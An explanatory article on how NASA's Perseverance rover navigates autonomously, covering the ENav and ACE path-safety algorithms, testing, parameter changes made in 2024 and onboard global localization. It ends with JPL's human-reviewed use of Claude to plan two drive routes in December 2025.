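Suppose the rover is driving its tenth metre. The second computer is processing the pictures the rover took at the start of that metre. Meanwhile, the main computer adds the terrain from the pictures taken at the start of the ninth metre to its map and uses the map to plan the eleventh metre. When the rover finishes the tenth metre, it can continue without stopping.

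The software therefore plans from a place the rover has not yet reached. It starts with the rover's position at the beginning of the current metre, measured by visual odometry, adds the movement recorded since then by the wheels and the inertial unit, and predicts where the rover will be at the end of the metre. If the rover slips on the way, the prediction is wrong, and a path that was safe from the predicted position may not be safe from the real one.

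Two precautions reduce this risk. The software waits for the latest visual odometry result before choosing a path. It also retests the chosen motion just before the rover executes it, using a newer estimate of the rover's position. If the software has found no safe motion by the end of the current step, the rover stops while the software keeps searching.

Without this overlap, Perseverance would drive less than half as fast. With all the improvements, JPL puts its autonomous speed at about 110 metres per hour, compared with 15 to 18 for Curiosity. Both rovers' wheels have a top speed of about 150 metres per hour.

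### How ENav chooses a path

The third remedy was new path-planning software, Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav). *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation (Pre-Print Version)* (Abcouwer, Daftry et al., 2020) describes its planning cycle.

ENav uses the height map around the rover to update a coarser map of penalties that covers a larger area. Steep or rough ground has a higher penalty, and a keep-out zone has an infinite one. The software then combines 14 options for turning on the spot, including no turn, with 11 possible arcs of 3 metres and another 11 possible arcs after each of those. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead.

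For each candidate path, ENav adds up the driving and steering time, a penalty for the terrain along the path, and an estimated penalty for getting from the path's end to the goal. It calculates the last penalty with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route through a network with the lowest total. Then it ranks the candidates from lowest total to highest.

ENav next tests whether the paths are safe, using Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), which checks the rover's position at regular intervals along a path. One check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Checking all 1,694 paths every 25 centimetres would take more than 22,000 checks and over three minutes, so ENav works down the list from the top. After finding a safe path, it keeps checking up to a set limit, then takes the best safe path found so far. As *MLNav* (2022) points out, a better path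 may lie below the point where the search ends.

The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen path, or turns through the first 30 degrees if the path begins with a turn, and then the cycle repeats. On easy ground, one of the first candidates usually passes. Among rocks, many may fail before ENav finds a safe one. The rover may then reach the end of its current step while the search is still running, which the engineers call "overthinking".

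### How ACE checks a path

Working out exactly how the rover would settle on uneven ground normally takes repeated trial and correction, which was still too slow for Perseverance's processor. ACE calculates only how bad the result could be. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, set out four steps:

1. For a given position and heading, ACE draws a rectangle on the map around each wheel. This "wheel box" covers everywhere the wheel could touch the ground, whatever the rover's tilt and suspension angles.
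2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. It uses the geometry of the suspension to turn these heights into upper and lower bounds on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and ground clearance.
4. It compares the worst values with the safety limits. It also limits the height range within each box, which is how far a wheel might drop. If any value breaks its limit, ACE rejects the path.

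The third step depends on a simple relation. If a rigid arm of the suspension rests on two points a distance L apart, at heights z₁ and z₂, its angle is

angle = a + arcsin((z₁ − z₂) ÷ L)

where a is the angle when both points are level. The arcsine always increases as the height difference increases. The largest possible angle therefore occurs when the first point is as high as it can be and the second as low as it can be:

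largest angle = a + arcsin((z₁,max − z₂,min) ÷ L)

Swapping the extremes gives the smallest angle. With three wheels on each side, there are eight combinations of highest and lowest positions to consider, and no intermediate position can be worse. ACE works upwards from the wheels to the joints and then to the body. Some of its bounds combine positions that cannot occur together, such as the same rear wheel being at its highest and lowest at once. These bounds are wider than necessary but still safe.

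For clearance, ACE takes the lowest point that the rover's underside could reach and subtracts the highest ground beneath the body, even if the two points are not directly above each other. Here is a simplified example with illustrative numbers, which leaves out tilt. The underside is normally 60 centimetres above the ground. Dips in the wheel boxes could lower the rover by 8 centimetres, and a rock under the body is 30 centimetres tall:

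60 − 8 − 30 = 22 centimetres

If the limit is 25 centimetres, ACE rejects the position. On level ground the wheels could not drop, the clearance would be 30 centimetres, and the rover could drive over the same rock. GESTALT, which usually limits steps to 20 centimetres, would have rejected the rock in both cases.

ACE's bounds are exact on perfectly flat ground and widen as the ground becomes more uneven, so it is more cautious on uneven ground. GESTALT fitted flat planes to the terrain, which tends to overestimate clearance on curved ground. Engineers had to set GESTALT's limits strictly enough for the worst terrain, which made it too cautious everywhere else.

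ENav also allows for slip by estimating it from the slope and making the wheel boxes longer and wider to match. Boxes further along a path are larger still, because the rover's position there is less certain. A path across a slippery slope can therefore fail the check if it passes close to a rock, even if the planned wheel tracks miss the rock.

### Tests before launch

Engineers began testing ENav before most of the rover's other driving software existed. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that generated varied terrain like that at the candidate landing sites and modelled slip, camera images and planning during motion. The team wrote ENav in the flight software's programming language so that they could later move the same code to the rover. They ran Monte Carlo tests, which repeat a drive many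 times under varied conditions, in parallel on cloud computers.

In simulations of this kind reported by Abcouwer and colleagues, the rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. Of the trials, 780 were on "complex" terrain, with slopes above 15 degrees or more than 7% CFA. ENav's average success rate in these was 69.9%, with less weight given to terrain that is rarer on Mars. Its paths were 25.4% longer than a straight line, and it was overthinking in 20% of planning cycles. Every failure came from running out of time or finding no path, and the rover did not break a safety limit in any trial.

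The same team tried to reduce overthinking with a neural network that predicted which ground ACE would reject. ENav used the predictions only to sort candidate paths, and ACE still had to approve the final one. Overthinking fell to 7.1% of cycles. The success rate rose to 72.5%, a change within the margin of error. The team did not run the network on the rover's processor, so it could not tell how much of the saved time the network would use.

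Otsu and colleagues compared ACE with the older method by simulating 20-metre drives on 80 flat terrains, 20 at each of four rock densities. They kept the same path search and changed only the safety check. They used a reconstruction of GESTALT because the original was hard to extract from the flight software. At 10% CFA, the reconstruction reached the goal in 40% of runs, and at 15% it never did. With ACE, the planner succeeded in at least 95% of runs up to 15%, but much less often at 20%. A planner with a perfect safety check always found a way through, so ACE was still rejecting some usable paths.

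In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true tilt and clearance always stayed within ACE's bounds. In a test with real cameras, the engineers drove Athena, a research rover about the size of Spirit, for 130 metres on slopes at JPL, and the bounds held for 98.74% of measurements. The largest errors were about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance. ACE's guarantee depends on an accurate map, and these errors came from mistakes in the stereo measurements used to build it. Widening the height range in each wheel box by 15 millimetres at both ends made the bounds hold for 100% of measurements, but it also made ACE more conservative.

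The longest trials used Scarecrow, a testbed rover with nearly the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. It had about a third of the mass, so its weight on Earth was close to that of Perseverance on Mars. Over 42 days the engineers drove it across a test yard with slopes of up to 30 degrees and rocks covering 15% of the ground. They kept changing both the software and the yard, so the trials produced few statistics. Because Scarecrow's software ran on a laptop, the engineers had to time ACE separately on the type of processor that Perseverance would carry. By the end of the campaign, Scarecrow could drive about 40 metres through the rocks without hitting its underside on one.

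## Perseverance on Mars: how its driving authority grew, 2021 to 2026

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021 and drove 4.9 kilometres in its first 13 months. It drove slightly further, 5,063 metres, in the month-long Rapid Traverse campaign from 14 March to 14 April 2022, on its way to an ancient river delta. It used AutoNav for 94.8% of that distance. Curiosity had driven only 1,117 metres with AutoNav in almost ten years.

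Rankin and colleagues explain that planners chose the route to the delta to suit AutoNav. The straight line was 2.4 kilometres long, but it crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops where planners expected many sols with less than 50 metres of progress. They chose a way around that was twice as long, over ground that AutoNav could cross at 200 to 250 metres per sol. The trip took 24 drives, two more than they had forecast.

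For the last three sols of the campaign, data from Mars arrived too late for the planning shifts, so planners prepared each sol's drive without knowing how the previous one had ended. They sent the previous sol's route again with more waypoints at the end. The rover had stored the number of the leg it had reached, so it could skip the finished legs and carry on. It drove 699.9 metres this way.

Perseverance made the longest single-sol drive on sol 1540, 19 June 2025, covering 411.7 metres in 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The team started the drive as soon as the motors were warm and used the local slope to work out how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered the cameras' view. On 11 October 2026, a drive of 91 metres brought the rover's total to 45.22 kilometres, past Opportunity's 45.16, as collectSPACE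 reported. Perseverance took five and a half years to cover that distance, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity.

On Perseverance, AutoNav was only slightly slower than using visual odometry to follow a path sent from Earth. Up to September 2024, AutoNav drives averaged 92 metres per hour and the others averaged 99. On Spirit and Opportunity, AutoNav had been less than a third as fast as directed driving.

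### What "over 90% autonomous" counts

Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, quotes Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the rover's robotic operations team, who credits the distance record to the rover "making its own decisions about the path". JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) puts the autonomous share of the journey at more than 90%. That figure includes driving in which the rover made no decisions about the path. Verma and colleagues give the breakdown up to sol 1265, in September 2024:

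| Drive mode | Distance | Share | In the 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | 22,332 m | 75.1% | Yes |
| GUARDED | 180 m | 0.6% | Yes |
| UNGUARDED, with visual odometry and terrain mapping | 4,554 m | 15.3% | Yes |
| UNGUARDED, with visual odometry only | 2,405 m | 8.1% | No |
| UNGUARDED, with neither | 316 m | 1.1% | No |

The first three rows add up to 91%. In the third, the software mapped the terrain but could not change the path. Because of this mapping, AutoNav probably has a map ready when it takes over. The engineers who built ENav state the claim more precisely in a passage quoted by IFLScience, saying that about 90% of the driving "has used ENav to evaluate the terrain".

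Perseverance was therefore free to steer around hazards on about three quarters of its route, compared with 6.2% for Curiosity. Perseverance's share hardly changed over the following year, although the ground became much steeper. By sol 1710, in December 2025, AVOID_ALL accounted for 75.3% of the distance and UNGUARDED for 23.4%.

These are shares of the commanded distance, which had reached 42.3 kilometres by that sol. NASA's public count passed 42.195 kilometres, the length of a marathon, only on 14 June 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Wheel slip probably explains much of the difference.

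### Two months without AutoNav

At landing, engineers allowed ENav to plan paths with a tilt of no more than 16 degrees. They based this limit on the worst performance of the Scarecrow testbed rover in pure sand dunes. The limit caused little trouble for three years, because most of the crater floor was flat. Route planners had sometimes worried about rockier areas, but AutoNav had always found a way through.

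On sol 1096, 20 March 2024, Perseverance entered an area with steeper slopes and more closely spaced rocks. Several drives ended early because AutoNav could find no safe path. Tall sand ripples filled the river valley to the north for the next kilometre, so there was no easy detour. For two months, planners drove the rover only as far as they could see in its latest images.

The 35 drives they planned this way averaged 43 metres. The mission's 143 AutoNav drives averaged 130 metres, a rate that would have covered the same distance in about 12 drives. This comparison favours AutoNav, which had mostly driven on easier ground. Even so, AutoNav's stops, which kept the rover safe, were slowing its progress and leaving planners to do work the software was supposed to take over.

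Once Perseverance had passed the deepest ripples, planners found a way to take it down into the valley sooner than they had intended. On sol 1159, 24 May, it reached the flat valley floor, where AutoNav worked again. The rover covered the next 1.1 kilometres in nine drives.

### Which limits the team changed

Meanwhile, the project's managers had made AutoNav's performance a high priority. In April 2024, rover planners, current and former ENav developers, and the analysts who review each drive formed a group called the AutoNav Roundtable. They examined every AutoNav fault of the mission, collected stereo images of the difficult terrain, and restored the Monte Carlo simulator that engineers had used before launch. Then they went through the software's settings one by one.

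| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tilt ENav may plan | 16° | 20° from sol 1124, 24° from sol 1246 |
| Smallest clearance under the rover | 25 cm | 20 cm |
| Limit on average drive motor current | 1 A | 2 A |
| Slip that stops an AutoNav drive | 60% | Up to 80%, depending on terrain |
| Measured tilt that stops the rover | 25° | 25° |

The group reduced the required clearance after confirming that the rover did not need the extra 5 centimetres. In the earlier worked example, ACE rejected a position with 22 centimetres of clearance, but it would accept that position under the new limit.

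The team raised the tilt limit to 20 degrees on 18 April 2024. On sol 1244, in August, Perseverance began its climb towards the crater rim with its first AutoNav drive up a continuous 20-degree slope. That drive and the next stopped because ENav found no path. Engineers ran thousands of simulated drives with a higher limit, found that the rover still drove safely and successfully, and raised the limit to 24 degrees.

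The reactive limit, which applies to the rover's measured tilt regardless of what ENav planned, stayed at 25 degrees. Raising the planning limit gave ENav more paths to choose from without letting the rover tilt further before it stopped. It also cut the margin between the two limits from 9 degrees to 1. On the steepest paths, a small error in the map or a wheel sinking into sand could now trigger a stop.

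Between sol 1246 and the autumn of 2024, no drive ended because the rover could not find a path. Slip became the main obstacle. From sol 1251 to sol 1264, excessive slip stopped four out of five drives, three of them while AutoNav was in control.

### Local slip tables

ENav sizes its wheel boxes using a table of the slip expected at each tilt. If the table overestimates slip, the boxes are too large, and ACE rejects safe paths. If it underestimates slip, a wheel may land outside its box, on ground ACE has not checked.

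Until 2024 Perseverance used a single slip table for all terrain, which engineers had compiled from Curiosity's drives and from tests on Earth. The team then prepared a set of tables from Curiosity's data and Perseverance's first 1,250 sols, ranging from low to high slip. When the rover enters a stretch of uniform ground, the team compares the rover's measured slip with the tables and selects the one that fits.

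A high-slip table also lets planners raise the slip limit, because ACE has already allowed for the extra sliding. This works best on steep slopes with few rocks, where the larger wheel boxes contain few obstacles, so ENav can still find a path.

The team first used the new tables on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that the rover climbed between sols 1283 and 1305. The climb took place in September and October 2024. Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but Verma and colleagues date sol 1281 to 26 September 2024.

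Route planners expected an easy climb because the ground resembled soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the ground was much looser, and many drives stopped early even with the higher slip limits. Planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the northern side and guessed that the wheels would grip better there. They got the rover across by driving it sideways to the slope, backwards, or both, and it then reached the top.

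At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees. The scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to examine and moved on.

### A slope with nothing to track

Near the top of the rim, the ground was firm, but it looked so uniform that visual odometry could not find enough features to track. It failed 34 times over 75 metres of driving on sols 1339, 1342 and 1347, in late November and early December 2024. That was 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. Combined with its success rate of 99.83% over the mission, this implies roughly 80 failures in some 48,000 attempts.

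Visual odometry failures ended the first two drives early, because the rover normally stops when there are too many. For the third, planners replaced that protection with their own slip check, which required one successful measurement every 20 metres. According to the rover's mechanical specifications, it can still free itself after turning its wheels far enough to travel 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also been firm on the previous drives, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in.

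Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres of that drive, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more texture. After Opportunity became stuck at Purgatory, its planners at first allowed only 5 metres between slip checks on sand. Perseverance's planners allowed 20 metres, but only for one drive and on ground the rover had already tested.

### New software, switched off

Some of the Roundtable's improvements required new code. Engineers made 14 changes to the rover's driving software, 12 of them to ENav, and packaged them so that the update would replace only that software. They still needed to test the changes on the full-scale testbed rover, but it could not drive.

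JPL had removed several of the testbed rover's wheel motors for endurance tests. Engineers had designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres, but NASA now wanted it to last for up to 100 so that it could support a future mission to bring its samples to Earth. The motors passed tests equivalent to 150 kilometres. The testbed rover returned to service in March 2025 with no motors on its middle wheels, which rolled freely. Managers postponed the final software review by six weeks, but the driving team still could not finish its tests in time.

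The managers decided to send the software anyway. Engineers first finished testing every change that they could not switch off, and they kept the other new features disabled on Mars until they had tested those too. Perseverance began using the update on 8 August 2025, and some tests were still unfinished in early 2026. Staff shortages contributed to the delay. Over about a year, the robotic operations team lost 25 people, more than half its members, and budget cuts allowed it to replace only 40% of them.

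Planners also wanted the rover to turn on the spot less often. These turns require steering each corner wheel by about 90 degrees on average, and in August 2023 the rover's steering had stalled against rocks that were mostly buried. In October 2026, Maimone told reporters that the newest software "teaches Perseverance to steer less and roll more".

### How the rover finds its place on the map

Visual odometry measures each step well, but its small errors add up over a long drive. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes a 655-metre drive during which the uncertainty in the rover's position grew from zero to almost 33 metres, or about 5% of the distance.

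This kind of uncertainty stopped the sol 385 drive between two crater rims, because the software enlarges every keep-out zone and shrinks every keep-in zone to allow for it. If two keep-out zones are 50 metres apart, an uncertainty of 10 metres extends each zone by 10 metres and narrows the gap to 30, while an uncertainty of 25 metres closes it. If uncertainty grew at the same rate as in the 655-metre drive, the gap would close after about 500 metres of driving, even if the ground between the zones were perfectly safe.

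Until 2026 only people could reset the uncertainty. Specialists on Earth compared a panorama from the rover with orbital images and sent the corrected position with the next plan, which could take a day or more. Global localization lets the rover do this itself:

1. The rover stops and takes five pairs of stereo images, which together cover a full circle.
2. The software converts them into a view from directly above.
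3. It compares this view with the orbital map stored on board and finds the best match.
4. The main computer corrects the rover's position and replaces the accumulated uncertainty with the much smaller uncertainty of the match.

NASA says the calculation takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres, but Verma and colleagues expect an uncertainty of 1 to 2 metres to remain. Either uncertainty would be small enough to reopen the gap in the example.

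The main computer would need hours for this work, so JPL uses a processor that the rover carried to communicate with Ingenuity, a small helicopter, now retired. The processor is a commercial smartphone chip at least 20 times as fast as the main computer, but its memory has no protection against radiation and cannot correct its own errors. Engineers noticed damage to the memory when repeated calculations with the same images gave positions that differed by up to a millimetre. They found at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold a 1, and wrote software to avoid the affected areas.

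Because more memory cells may fail, the rover also repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. This guards against memory errors but would not catch a consistent mistake in matching the terrain. Engineers tested the matching separately with panoramas from 264 earlier stops, and the software found the right position every time.

The team introduced the system in stages. In July 2023 the team showed that the new program could run on the helicopter processor without interfering with the helicopter's own software. In September 2023 the rover processed old images and produced the expected results. The first complete test was planned for late 2024, but two software bugs and then the faulty memory delayed it.

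The rover first used the full system on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first calculation failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical positions, and the main computer accepted the result. JPL's *Perseverance Pinpoints Its Location at ‘Mala Mala’* (2026) describes the area as relatively featureless, so it was a demanding place to start. The second use, on 16 February, needed only two calculations.

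Both fixes came after the rover had finished driving. In October 2026 Maimone said the newest software also checks the rover's position against orbital maps during a drive. The longest drive in one sol was still 411.7 metres, in June 2025. Global localization should help more with plans that cover several sols, because within one sol daylight usually runs out before uncertainty about the rover's position grows large enough to stop the drive. Maimone named glare from the low Sun as the next problem to solve.

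### Routes chosen by Claude

Global localization moved a task from Earth to the rover. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL gave a task of its human planners to Anthropic's Claude, which did the work on Earth. Claude identified outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital data and laid out a continuous route with waypoints. It wrote the route in Rover Markup Language, the format that human planners use, according to R&D World.

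The engineers still decided whether to send the commands. Besides reviewing the route, they ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 of its data values. JPL says this was to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's software. Engineers can use this kind of simulation to find a faulty command, but not to find a rock missing from the orbital images.

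ENav was still responsible for finding such rocks. Claude's waypoints marked where the rover should go next, while ENav mapped the ground and chose each short stretch of the path between them. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows the alternative paths that the rover evaluated. The rover covered the 246 metres in two and a half hours, close to AutoNav's usual speed.

If Claude had routed the rover through a dense group of rocks, ENav would probably have steered around them or stopped. Soft sand was the greater danger, because ENav cannot recognise it. When the engineers corrected the route in the corridor between sand ripples, they were therefore guarding against a hazard that the rover might not have detected in advance. The two drives, 456 metres in all, show that Claude could produce a usable route under close review, but they are too few to show how often its routes would need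 correcting.
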